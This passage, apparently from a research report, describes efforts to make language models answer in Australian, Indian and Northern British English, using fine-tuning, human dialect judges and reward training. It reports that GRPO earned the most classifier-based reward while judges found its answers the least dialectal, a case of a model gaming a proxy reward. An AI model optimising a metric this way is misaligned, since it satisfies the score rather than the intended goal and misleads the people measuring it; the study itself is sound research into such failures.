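Painter and colleagues also found that recognisable dialect features were nearly absent from the original models' output, and remained so after continued pretraining on 18 Englishes and after ordinary instruction training. The features appeared only when the researchers fine-tuned the models on answers that Multi-VALUE had rewritten into Australian, Indian or Northern British English.

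Two speakers of each variety compared answers from Llama 3.1 8B without knowing which version had written them. Excluding ties, they judged the dialect-tuned model more dialectal in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British. The figure for Australian English was 48%, which is no better than chance, and the two Australian judges hardly agreed.

The researchers then trained the models further with rewards. For two of the three methods, 80% of the reward depended on how many dialect features from the eWAVE atlas a classifier detected in an answer. GRPO, the method that collected the most reward, produced the answers that judges found least dialectal. For Llama and Qwen, its answers also contained fewer dialect markers than those of the other methods, according to an independent count. These differences could not have been inferred from scores on GLUE, VALUE and the other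 benchmarks, which changed little and in no consistent direction.

Part of the trouble is that the target is based on eWAVE, which lists features that occur in a variety, and an answer can contain many of them without sounding like any particular speaker. One Northern British answer described advice that helps people make decisions that "align with me core values", where "me" is regional but the rest is ordinary chatbot prose.

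Continued pretraining on dialect text can improve or worsen a model's ability to predict and understand text. Getting the model to answer in that dialect is therefore a separate task. It took examples of such answers, and checking the results took people who speak the dialect.
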